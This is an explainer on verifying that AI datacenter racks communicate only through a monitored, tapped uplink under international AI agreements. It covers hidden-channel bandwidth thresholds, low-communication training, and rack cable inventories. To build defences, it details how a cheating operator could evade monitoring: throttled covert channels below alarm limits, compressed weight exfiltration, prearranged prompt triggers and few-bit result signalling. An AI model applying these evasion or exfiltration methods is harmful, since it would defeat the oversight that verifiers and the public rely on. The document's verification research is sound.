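# Physical isolation of AI datacenter racks: how to show that they communicate only through the monitored uplink

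## What is the isolation assumption, and who relies on it?

An AI datacenter is a building full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. If governments ever agree to limit what happens in these buildings, each will want to check that the others comply. Several recent proposals would do this by monitoring the one network connection through which the computers exchange data with the outside world, and working out from that traffic what the computers had been doing. This method depends on the isolation assumption, which is hard to establish. It is the claim that the computers exchange no significant information except through the monitored connection.

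Writers on the subject call the two sides the prover and the verifier. The prover operates the datacenter and claims to follow the agreed rules. The verifier, which might be a rival government or an international inspectorate, checks that claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) distinguishes this cooperative kind of checking from unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and spying, which need no help from the state being checked. Cooperation lets the verifier's inspectors walk through the building, trace cables and install sensors. Nearly all the difficulty in verifying isolation comes from the possibility that the prover allows this and still cheats.

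### The machines and their networks

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, Cankaya bases his estimates on a unit sold by the manufacturer Supermicro. It has 32 servers with eight accelerators each, 256 in all, and is worth about $10 million. Accelerators are the chips, such as GPUs, that do the heavy computation in AI. The servers stand in cabinets, or racks, and a group of racks wired together as one unit is called a pod. A site with 200,000 accelerators would hold just under 800 of these pods. The company xAI built its Colossus 1 datacenter on the same platform, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $9.3 billion.

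Each server sits on several networks at once:

- The north-south uplink connects the racks with the outside world. It carries users' requests and the model's answers, along with diagnostics and administrators' logins.
- The compute fabric joins accelerators to each other so that hundreds of them can work on one model. It carries raw intermediate numbers in enormous volume.
- The storage fabric joins the servers to the machines that hold training data and saved models.
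- An out-of-band management network gives staff a way into a server whose main software has crashed.

The compute and storage fabrics together make up the east-west links, which connect machines inside the building. Cankaya's diagrams omit the out-of-band network for simplicity, which is reasonable in a note about taps. An inspector cannot omit it, because it also runs to the servers, and a data cable can carry results whatever its official purpose.

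The listed networks are also not always physically separate. Some sites run storage traffic and ordinary management traffic through the same switches. Only the switch settings keep the two apart, and whoever administers the switch can change them. Cankaya therefore prefers physically separate networks, because the location of a wire is better evidence of separation than the labels on the data it carries.

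Verification proposals focus on the uplink because it carries relatively little data. Using throughput figures published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Cankaya estimates that one pod generates about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it packaging, that comes to 0.77 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card can handle. The whole 200,000-accelerator site would produce around 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times larger, the monitoring hardware would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the price of Colossus 1. That estimate covers optical transceivers and processors, but not the cost of making sure that data can leave only through the uplink.

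### What a verifier can learn from the uplink

The basic instrument is a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the scheme handles a single request. A user's prompt enters the pod over the uplink, and the answer leaves the same way. For each group of data packets, the tap computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if one bit of the data changes and reveals nothing about the content. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the full record.

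Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover feeds that data into a sealed set of computers inside the facility, some trusted by one side and some by the other. These computers repeat the computation with the prover's declared model and compare the results. If the prover can't produce the data, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, either the prover declared something false or the equipment malfunctioned, and an investigation follows.

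Traffic at the edge of the pod can reveal what happened on a chip inside, because the prover has to send the chips instructions and get the results back. A forbidden computation is of little use if its output never leaves the pod. Cankaya writes in the research note that no other taps would be necessary, in theory, if the north-south traffic were perfectly captured and screened. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that a tap at the uplink stops the prover from taking out the results of a covert computation but doesn't directly prevent the computation itself.

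Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence, however much traffic the site handles. All the statistical confidence in these schemes depends on isolation, because *p* covers only traffic that crossed the tap. A result that left by radio or in somebody's pocket produced no hash, so no number of challenges would find it.

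Cankaya's system overview assumes the worst case, in which the prover trying to get around the tap is a government working with all its domestic companies and the best hackers in the world. Perfect security against such an opponent looks hopeless, and the overview doesn't aim for it. It assumes the prover is what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya writes that deterrence works when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

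Repetition favours the verifier. If a hidden channel has an independent 10 percent chance of being discovered each month, its chance of surviving a year is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. But Cankaya gives two reasons why this kind of calculation is optimistic. First, the prover can practise in secret on a replica of the monitored installation, so the verifier will mostly face attacks that the prover already has reason to think are safe. Second, anomalies are ambiguous. An extra cable behind a rack may be part of a plot or something a technician left behind, and a prover who can always claim the innocent explanation has less to fear. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on escalating steps of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but he does not specify what those steps would be.

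The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, which may want to steal the prover's models. A microphone or radio receiver next to the servers could help it do so. In Cankaya's design, the verifier's sensors therefore send out nothing except an alarm. Even an honest prover has good reasons to insist on such restrictions, so any evidence for isolation has to be collected under them.

### Where the proposals state the assumption

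The system overview assumes that the prover can communicate with a monitored pod only across the tapped uplink. Cankaya puts the secure setup of the system out of scope, but he lists what he expects physical security to provide. Continuous monitoring must cover who enters, which devices they touch, whether the servers give off suspicious amounts of radio or sound, the cabling of the taps, and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would occasionally sample other things, such as the optical components and the sensors themselves. Chips that the relying party did not make and assemble at home stay untrusted even after inspection. He asserts all this from his own research and conversations with security experts, and asks readers to say where he is wrong, so it is best read as a list of requirements.

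In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, Cankaya and colleagues call isolation of the cluster "a requirement, but a separate challenge". They acknowledge that their whole architecture depends on their device being the only communication channel. They name radio emission, signals on power lines and heat as routes that could bypass it, and say they do not address the physical monitoring needed to rule these out.

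*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) asks for something weaker. Its tapping protocol requires the verifier to establish limits on "significant data exchanges via side-channels", and it suggests doing so with physical inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors. The taps could sit at every accelerator or every server, so the boundary to secure would enclose much less than a building. But the scheme depends far less on isolation than one that relies on the uplink alone, because taps are only one of its six layers. Two of the others, whistleblower programmes and security features built into the chips, would still work if a rack turned out to have a second way of communicating.

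Harack and colleagues propose "digital perimeters", which Cankaya and colleagues cite as one of the off-chip approaches they build on. The operator's equipment commits to the traffic of a whole cluster by producing fingerprints that nobody can later change without detection. This record is complete only if no traffic enters or leaves the cluster by another route. Harack and colleagues also list the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the general difficulties of AI verification. That difficulty applies to isolation, which is largely a claim that no other route exists.

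*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both parties monitor the fence and the portals through which material enters and leaves, similar to monitoring under the START nuclear treaty, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. It deals mostly with people moving chips. The blog post *If you can't trust then verify* retells Cankaya's proposal in simplified form under the name "Glass Perimeter". It deals with physical security in a footnote that mentions tamper-evident housings and video cameras.

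### Five claims inside one assumption

No single test could confirm the whole assumption. Splitting it into testable parts requires distinguishing two terms that people often confuse. A side channel is a physical effect, such as radio emission, sound, heat or power draw, that can carry information even though it isn't meant for communication. A covert channel is any route that someone deliberately uses to send hidden information. Fan noise is a side channel, and it also becomes a covert channel if the prover varies it on purpose to send a message. An unlisted fibre between two racks is only a covert channel, because fibre is meant for communication.

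Cankaya and colleagues also apply the term side channel to effects inside the tapped fibre, such as the timing or polarisation of the light, and they treat messages hidden in legitimate content separately, as steganography. Those signals pass through the tap, where other defences have to deal with them. Isolation concerns whatever goes around the tap, and it comes down to five claims that an inspector could try to refute:

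1. Every cable is accounted for. Each cable that crosses the boundary has a known purpose, and each one meant for data passes through a tap.
2. No hidden transmitter is present. Nobody has concealed hardware built to communicate by radio or light in the racks or around them.
3. Unintended leakage is too weak to matter. Ordinary servers radiate, hum and heat the air, but an outside receiver could not extract a useful amount of information from this.
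4. Nobody carries data in or out by hand.
5. All of this stays true over time, through repairs, upgrades and changes of staff.

The claims about cables, transmitters and hand-carried data each assert that something is absent. A single discovery can refute such a claim, while a clean inspection shows only that the inspectors found nothing with the instruments they used. The claim about leakage concerns an amount, because servers always leak a little. The parties therefore need to measure the leakage and compare it with a threshold, which depends on what a cheater could do with a slow trickle of data. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block all leakage is probably futile. The claim about time requires an ongoing arrangement, with guards, seals or sensors, rather than a single inspection.

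Carrying data by hand belongs on the list because a drive that fits in a pocket can hold a complete model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends pointing the cameras inside a datacenter at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies them. A camera aimed at the chips may well miss a technician who swaps a small drive, so the same portals and cameras would need a stricter search routine to support the isolation claim.

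Isolation matters more for outgoing data than for incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on hidden messages into the datacenter, because users' prompts are free-form and could conceal instructions anyway. Ruling out every secret receiver would therefore gain a verifier rather little. Isolation at a known site also doesn't help against a site the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden datacenters as a separate goal with its own methods.

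### Where to draw the line

An isolation claim is meaningful only once the parties specify what is isolated from what. The isolation boundary is the line that only monitored links may cross, and it can run around the building, each pod or each rack. Cankaya expects the prover and verifier to negotiate this boundary.

| Boundary | Links that can run freely inside | Links to cut or watch | Main difficulty |
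|---|---|---|---|
| Building | All compute and storage links, internal management | The few fibre uplinks that leave the site | A large space with many people and much equipment in it |
| Pod of a few hundred accelerators | Compute links within the pod | The pod's uplink, management cables, links to other pods and to outside storage | Large training runs span many pods |
| Single rack | Links between servers in the cabinet | Every compute, storage, uplink and management cable that leaves the cabinet | One model may need several racks |

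The building is the natural boundary to isolate when starting from the network, because all traffic with the outside world must cross the site's edge. Cankaya notes that a tap there covers all of this traffic, provided the facility is otherwise cut off. However, much of the activity inside the building goes unobserved. The machines can exchange any data with each other, and an undeclared result can sit in storage for months until there is an opportunity to move it.

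A pod boundary suits inference, the running of finished models for users, because the heavy traffic among accelerators stays inside and the tap records prompts, answers and the files that enter and leave the pod. It works poorly for training because the accelerators in a large run must keep synchronising with each other. Cankaya therefore sees a choice between a boundary around the entire training cluster and much more demanding taps on the fast internal links. Pod sizes also vary enormously, and Google's can exceed 9,000 of its TPU chips. Cankaya points out that a complete frontier training run could finish inside one such pod without crossing any tap on the compute links between pods.

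A rack boundary leaves the least room for hidden activity but interferes most with the work. In the DeepSeek deployment that Cankaya's traffic estimate is based on, each unit that generates text runs on 18 servers, too many to fit in one rack of that type, so cutting the links between racks would split the running model. This is somewhat less of a problem with the newest racks, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 accelerators by copper within a single rack. More kinds of work will fit inside one rack as such systems grow. Simple optical taps work only on fibre, so they cannot read the traffic between those chips, which gives a verifier more reason to care about what leaves the rack.

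Shrinking the boundary also makes it easier for a hidden transmitter to reach a receiver outside it. With a boundary around the building, the signal has to get beyond the wall, but with a boundary around the pod, it only has to reach the nearest unmonitored device, perhaps a maintenance laptop or a temperature controller two metres away. Leakage too faint to detect from the street may be readable at that distance. A small boundary therefore makes sense only if the verifier also controls what stands next to it. In practice, the parties might want one boundary around the pods and another around the building.

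### When the operator is the suspect

Datacenters already have fences, badge readers, cameras and locked cages, but ordinary security assumes that the operator is the defender, who wants to find a rogue cable and tries to describe the site honestly in its logs and floor plans. Under a verification agreement, the operator is the prover, and those logs and floor plans become claims that need checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges existing fences and cameras likely to be sufficient for controlling what enters and leaves if both parties can monitor them. That conclusion depends heavily on the shared monitoring.

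Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat, since the aim is to stop the prover from communicating secretly with its own hardware. The comparison seems right, but it understates the difficulty, because a disloyal employee has to work around colleagues, locks and equipment that somebody else chose, while the prover chose the equipment itself. The prover may control both the sender, because it owns the servers and writes their software, and the receiver, because it owns the room next door, so it can tune the two to each other. Measurements of how much an ordinary server leaks by accident are therefore a poor guide to how much it could leak when its owner wants it to.

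Baker and colleagues describe the reverse case, a "trusted cluster" of computers that the verifier supplies to analyse the prover's confidential data. There the prover is the party worried about leaks, and it (or someone it trusts) manages the surrounding room. It can block the wires, put up a metal enclosure against radio waves if necessary, search people as they leave and watch what the screens display. For the racks that do the actual AI work, the verifier is the party worried about leaks, but it does not control the building. Standards for rooms that handle secret information are well established, but Cankaya notes that it is much less clear which defences one could add to existing datacenters, at massive scale, to stop their owners from bypassing the taps.

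## How much hidden communication would matter?

Every working server leaks a little information, so the parties have to agree on a rate of hidden communication they can tolerate. That rate depends on what the prover wants to send. A large AI model stored as a file takes up about a terabyte, a hundred million times as much as a 10-kilobyte written answer, so a channel too slow to carry the model in any practical time might still deliver the answer within minutes.

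If a message contains *S* bits and loses its value after *T* seconds, a channel slower than *S*/*T* bits per second is useless to the prover. Both quantities are hard to estimate, because compression shrinks *S* and a patient cheater can accept a large *T*. Some papers measure rates in bits and others in bytes. A limit of 1 MB/s allows 8 Mbit/s.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that someone hiding data in a model's output either gets caught or can send it only below a known rate. A threshold for physical isolation would set a similar limit, but based on measurements rather than a proof.

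### Sending out the results of secret inference

Cankaya considers a site with 100,000 accelerators that together generate about 10^8 tokens per second. Suppose the prover wants to smuggle out 0.1 percent of these, or 10^5 tokens per second. An ordinary answer takes 250 bytes per token, most of which is packaging. The prover would drop the packaging and send only each token's number in the model's vocabulary, which takes 16 to 32 bits. The hidden channel would then need 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s, or 160 to 320 kbit/s to smuggle out 0.01 percent.

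These are rough estimates, and Cankaya calls the scenario "somewhat arbitrary". The choice of percentage deserves the most scrutiny. At this site, 0.1 percent of the output is what 100 accelerators produce, and 0.01 percent is what ten produce. A government that wanted that much secret inference could probably buy the accelerators and run them in an office building, without smuggling anything past inspectors. For bulk output, 0.1 percent therefore already looks like a strict standard.

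The figure of 16 bits per token is harder to defend, because text is predictable. If the sender and receiver have the same language model, the sender only needs to transmit what the model doesn't predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to losslessly compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size as tokens. At that ratio, 0.1 percent of the site's output fits into roughly 170 kbit/s, and 0.01 percent into 17 kbit/s. When they had the model shorten its solutions to competition maths problems as much as possible before compressing them, the result was 3 to 4 percent of the original size. The lossless method fails if the two copies of the model differ even slightly in their arithmetic, but a prover who owns both ends is well placed to avoid that.

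In Cankaya's tests, fast image generation produced about 300 times as much data per accelerator-hour as text generation, so a threshold strict enough for text will also cover images.

All of these rates apply to the whole site. If the isolation boundary runs around each pod of 256 accelerators, about 390 pods share the allowance, which leaves each one 4 to 8 kbit/s for uncompressed text and about 400 bit/s for compressed text. The compressed-text rate is below the roughly 1 kbit/s of the fastest leak from ordinary hardware that Cankaya cites. Adding up the leaks from every pod is pessimistic, because hundreds of hidden channels in one hall would interfere with each other and each would give inspectors another chance to find something. Even so, a verifier who finds a small leak in one pod should multiply it by the number of pods before deciding whether it matters.

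### Synchronising training between racks

Training a model on many racks takes far more communication than running it. Usually, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. At every step, each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that gives the direction and size of that parameter's next adjustment. The groups then average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical.

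*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the training traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group sends 1.34 TB per step and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 GB/s (about 1 Tbit/s) in each direction. A group of 72 accelerators serving the same model to users produces only about 1.4 MB of tokens per second. Training traffic in both directions combined is at least 100,000 times larger.

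A proposal known as interconnect limits relies on the gap between the bandwidth that large training runs need and the bandwidth that inference needs. The verifier caps the bandwidth between groups of accelerators at a level that doesn't affect inference but makes large training runs impractically slow. Earlier papers argued for this on theoretical grounds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version.

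The experiment used two servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. The forbidden activity was further training, across both servers, of Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The permitted workloads were generating text answers with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second video clips with Wan2.2. A small program on each server reported traffic every 15 seconds.

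Averaged over five minutes, training traffic between the servers reached 2 to 3 GB/s, while text inference stayed around 10 kB/s. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, with bursts of about 700 kB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s, plus an alarm for any hour in which more than 2 GB crossed the link. Loading a model onto the accelerators is legitimate but breaks that limit. They suggest allowing rare bursts or sending the weights first through a server that the verifier trusts.

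Next they tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each group trains alone for *H* steps before communicating with the others. If θ_old is the shared model at the start of a round and θ_m is group *m*'s model after those *H* steps, the groups average the differences θ_old − θ_m and use the result to update the shared model. This cuts total traffic by roughly a factor of *H*.

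With *H* set to 500, a training run of Llama 3.1 8B moved about 100 GB between the servers, compared with more than 10 TB for the ordinary method. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. Those bursts still differed sharply from inference traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that their alarm rule catches them easily.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a prover can spread a burst out. At a steady 1 MB/s, 100 GB takes about 28 hours, or 50 hours if the prover also stays under the hourly alarm. The ordinary run would take about an hour and a half to move its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. If both runs need about the same amount of computing, the limit slows the DiLoCo run by a factor of about 20 to 35. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training prohibitively, for example 100-fold. A 20-fold slowdown would hurt, but it might not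 deter a government that badly wants the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the other weaknesses. They call their version "trivially spoofable" because the prover's own machines measure and report the traffic. The monitor did not cover management networks and could miss activity between its 15-second samples. They tested only small models on four accelerators, far from the scale of a production cluster. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a little conventional training, or LoRA, which adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Either might need much less traffic than the runs they measured.

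### Training methods that need less communication

Several papers from 2026 suggest that the training threshold will keep falling. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google in which the groups no longer wait for each other. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so the traffic is low and steady, without large bursts that could trigger an alarm. It used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for the conventional version. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

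Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *Covenant-72B*, training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Outside participants contributed the machines in return for rewards, and ordinary internet links connected them. Each participant needed only eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, about one server's worth, and synchronised every 30 steps. Participants also compressed what they sent by a factor of more than 146 using SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the largest changes to the model, coarsely rounded. Each participant keeps the discarded part in a running total and adds it to the next round, so the information still arrives, but later (*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, 2026).

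The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a conventional datacenter on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. This is evidence that low-communication training can produce a model of LLaMA-2's class, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and current frontier models are much more capable.

With Covenant's settings, the threshold in the DeepSeek example could be much lower. The method sends one value for every 64 parameters, which takes 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position). This shrinks a gradient exchange for 671 billion parameters from 1.34 TB to about 18 GB. With one exchange every 30 ten-second steps, each group has to send about 0.5 Gbit/s. If it could wait 500 steps between exchanges, as in the experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it would need only about 30 Mbit/s.

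None of these papers combines such heavy compression with such long gaps between exchanges on a model of that size, and the combination may not work well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that more steps between exchanges make the trained model worse, because the separate copies drift apart and their average becomes less useful for the next update. A cheater willing to accept a somewhat worse model, or to train ten times more slowly, could still use only a few megabits per second.

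Each group must also receive the others' updates, so this kind of cheating needs a two-way hidden channel. Free-form user prompts can carry a short hidden command, but they can hardly carry gigabytes of updates every few minutes. Secret receivers are therefore a greater concern for a boundary around a rack or pod than for one around the whole building.

Even the lowest of these rates is thousands of times faster than the leaks from ordinary hardware that Cankaya cites, so a prover who wants to synchronise training between racks in secret will need a cable or a purpose-built radio or light link. The prover might also avoid synchronising between racks at all. Cankaya expects a single rack of Nvidia's planned NVL576 system to be capable of training what now counts as a frontier model. A prover who trained on one rack would only have to get the finished model out.

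The 1 MB/s interconnect limit would be a poor general standard for isolation because it is meant to allow inference. At that rate, a hidden channel could carry 500,000 tokens per second at 16 bits each, more than Cankaya's estimate for the total output of a 256-accelerator pod.

### Copying out a model's weights

A model's weights are the numerical values of its parameters, and whoever has them can run the model anywhere. Most research on copying weights is about theft. To prevent it, some AI developers already cap the data that leaves their servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention Anthropic's security measures as an example. In verification the prover owns the model, so the worry is instead that it might train a forbidden model inside the monitored site and then move it to a site that nobody inspects.

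If searches at the door stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive, the prover has to send the weights through a hidden channel. The verifier's best protection is then the size of the file, because a large file takes longer to send. The table gives sending times for a channel that runs without interruption or errors.

| Message | 100 bit/s | 1 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
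| One 10 kB answer | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.00008 seconds |
| 1 TB model | 2,500 years | 250 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 160 years | 16 years | 6 days | 8 minutes |
| One 1.34 TB gradient exchange | 3,400 years | 340 years | 124 days | 3 hours |
| The same exchange, compressed to 18 GB | 47 years | 4.7 years | 1.7 days | 2.4 minutes |

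The times for the uncompressed model are upper bounds, because the weights could be compressed before they are sent. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss if the recipient puts some effort into restoring the model. They directly tested the abilities of restored models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the upper end of that range is a projection for models near the frontier.

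AI models age quickly, so a year seems a reasonable guess for how long the prover would be willing to wait. Keeping a 1 TB model inside for a year requires holding hidden communication below about 250 kbit/s. The threshold falls to 16 kbit/s with 16-fold compression and to 2.5 kbit/s with 100-fold compression.

For a site with 100,000 accelerators, limiting hidden communication to a total of around 10 kbit/s would rule out most of the bulk cheating: smuggling out compressed text at 0.01 percent of capacity, synchronising a large training run, and copying out a terabyte model within a year, unless the prover can compress the model more than about 25-fold. A more cautious verifier might insist on 2 kbit/s, which would prevent copying the model within a year even with 100-fold compression. Going far below 100 bit/s would gain little, because Cankaya guesses that about that much could leak through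 the monitored uplink even with good defences.

The parties should probably agree on a total volume as well as a rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that alarms based on the volume sent in an hour were much more reliable than alarms based on momentary speed, and the same reasoning applies over months. A channel of 100 bit/s that goes unnoticed for a year carries about 390 MB. That is far too little to hold a large model, but at 16 bits per token it is nearly 200 million tokens, or well over a thousand long books.

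### Long computations with short answers

All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that the prover wants to move a lot of data, which is the weakest point in the whole approach. Cankaya regards physical leaks as a negligible risk, given some basic defences, partly because a single question and answer of a few tens of kilobytes would take minutes to send. That is a good argument that a prover couldn't secretly serve millions of users this way, but the delay does little to stop one who wants a single report on a weapon design and can wait for it.

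Many valuable results are much shorter than a report. Rinberg and colleagues point out that identifying the best of *N* candidates takes only log₂ *N* bits if the recipient already has the list. The prover could prepare a million designs outside, have the racks evaluate them for months, and learn which one won from a 20-bit message, which takes a fifth of a second to send at 100 bit/s. The results of AI research are often short too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a significant share of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and the outcome of an expensive experiment may be only one bit, such as whether method A beat method B.

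Rinberg and colleagues also tried to measure how much a few bits can help. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Only the ten answers had to cross the channel. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but a stronger model could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

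Most of that gain had little to do with the bits Opus sent, so the figures are less alarming for anyone relying on a bandwidth limit than they would be on their own. In a control test, Haiku answered its own questions and so received nothing from outside. It still fixed 19 percent of its failures on a set of school maths problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it fixed 6.5 percent alone and 7.9 percent with Opus. On competition maths, Haiku did slightly better without Opus. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which a real sender would not have.

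So ten bits don't usually transfer a strong model's abilities to a weak one. In a simple example from Rinberg and colleagues, a small model that can't work out the first five decimal places of the square root of 17 won't gain much by asking whether its approach is right. The worrying cases are those where the recipient has already narrowed the problem down to a choice but needs a great deal of computing to make it. The experiment doesn't test these cases, and the log₂ *N* argument fully applies to them.

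Instructions sent inward can be just as small. The prover writes the software on its servers and could install the secret job long before it is needed, perhaps disguised as part of something legitimate. It would then need only a prearranged signal to start the job, such as an odd phrase in a customer's prompt, which would pass through the monitored uplink like any other prompt. A bandwidth limit can't prevent this if it still allows people to use the site.

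Lowering the threshold therefore can't solve the short-answer problem. Even at 1 bit/s, the 20-bit message would take only 20 seconds, and nobody could certify a building to anything like that standard. But the prover can't shrink the computation itself, which occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks and takes them away from their declared work, so a verifier who fears this kind of cheating has to account for the accelerators' time. Physical isolation is still very useful for an agreement that restricts large training runs or the spread of dangerous models, since both involve files that would take years to send through a slow leak. It is much less useful for an agreement that bans certain research, because the forbidden result might fit in a text message.

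## How can an inspector confirm that cables are disconnected?

A cable is by far the fastest way to bypass a monitored uplink. A single fibre link in a current AI rack carries 400 Gbit/s, enough to copy out a 1 TB model in 20 seconds. An inspector therefore has to find every cable that leaves the racks, agree with the operator on which ones the racks can work without, and confirm that those are disconnected.

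### What leaves a rack

The network equipment maker Cisco publishes a design, last updated in August 2026, for connecting 2 to 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators on 18 compute trays, which are flat servers that slide into the cabinet. Sixteen racks, with 1,152 accelerators in total, form the largest pod in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*. Cisco recommends building two copies of the compute fabric so that one failure can't stop the whole cluster. In that version, 184 data links leave each rack. Lenovo, which sells the same type of rack, lists the connections for power and cooling. The last column of the table assumes that the isolation boundary runs around a single rack.

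| Connection | Number per rack | Cut or keep? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fabric | 144 fibre links, 400 Gbit/s each | Cut |
| Converged network (storage, ordinary management, customers) | 36 fibre links, 400 Gbit/s each | Keep one or two behind a tap, cut the rest |
| Out-of-band management | 4 fibre links, 100 Gbit/s each | Cut, or replace with one slow, tapped link |
| Power | 6 or 8 heavy cables | Keep |
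| Coolant | Supply and return hoses | Keep |
| Cooling control and leak sensors | Depends on the site | Keep in some form |
| Extra earth cable | Optional | Keep if present |

Oracle's *Attach a Ground Cable (optional)* describes the earth cable for a different kind of rack, but any metal cabinet might have one. NVLink, the fastest link, joins the 72 accelerators to each other and never leaves the cabinet. It runs through copper cartridges at the back of the trays, according to Lenovo's *Rack front view*. Lenovo's NVLink switch trays have no optical sockets on the front for extending NVLink to another rack, which an inspector can confirm by looking.

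Cisco and NVIDIA both call the converged network "north-south", which can mislead an inspector because much of its traffic stays inside the building. In NVIDIA's account, its main users are storage systems in the same building. In Cisco's design, the same central switches connect the racks to each other, to storage, to the administrators' servers and to the customer's network. If the operator unplugged all 144 compute links, the racks could still reach each other through the other 36 links. Those have a nominal capacity of 14.4 Tbit/s, which is more than the roughly 1 Tbit/s in each direction that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes.

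The out-of-band management network is separate only inside the rack. Its cables run to two switches at the top of the rack, and the four uplinks from those switches connect to the central switches of the converged network. Each uplink has 200 times the capacity needed to synchronise the same model with the compression used for Covenant-72B.

The inventory should also list empty sockets, because someone could plug a cable into them later. Lenovo's compute trays have network, management, debug, USB and display sockets, and the NVLink switch trays have several more, for a total of over 200 per rack. Even the slowest of them could exceed the site's data limit. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the earlier GB200 rack, each NVLink switch has a serial console port with a default speed of 115,200 baud. That is about 92 kbit/s of usable data, nine times the 10 kbit/s limit for a whole site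 with 100,000 accelerators.

A parts list can omit cables, so an inspector also needs to look at the equipment. Cisco's list for 16 racks includes 5,920 single-mode fibre cables and 24 copper cables for managing the storage servers, but none for the management ports on the cluster's 99 switches outside the racks. Each of these switches has one management port, which Cisco notes needs a separate connection. An inspector who used the list as the inventory would therefore miss 99 cables.

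Far fewer links cross the boundary if it surrounds all 16 racks together, including their switches and storage. Counted rack by rack, 2,944 data links leave the racks, but only 72 fibre cables connect the whole group to the customer's network, plus whatever carries the switch management traffic. Those 72 cables can carry 28.8 Tbit/s, far more than text generation needs. At the rate Cankaya derives from DeepSeek's figures, 1,152 accelerators would produce about 3.5 Gbit/s of text. Newer accelerators are faster, but the operator could still disconnect nearly all of the cables and leave one or two connected through a tap.

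### The connections that have to stay

Each rack draws about 135 kW and gives off roughly 90 percent of its heat to liquid, so nobody can disconnect its power cables or coolant hoses while it runs. (Power cables can carry signals too, but the remedy for that is a filter.)

The cooling system's data links are harder to disconnect safely. NVIDIA describes three levels of leak detection for these racks: sensors inside each tray, sensing ropes along the pipes in the rack, and sensors at the units that distribute coolant to the racks. When the management software detects a leak at rack level, it immediately shuts off the output of the rack's power supplies. It also notifies the building's control system, which trips the circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves. Those messages travel over an ordinary two-way network connection. Some leak detectors for Lenovo's racks plug directly into the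 out-of-band management switch, so disconnecting the whole management network would also cut off their alarms.

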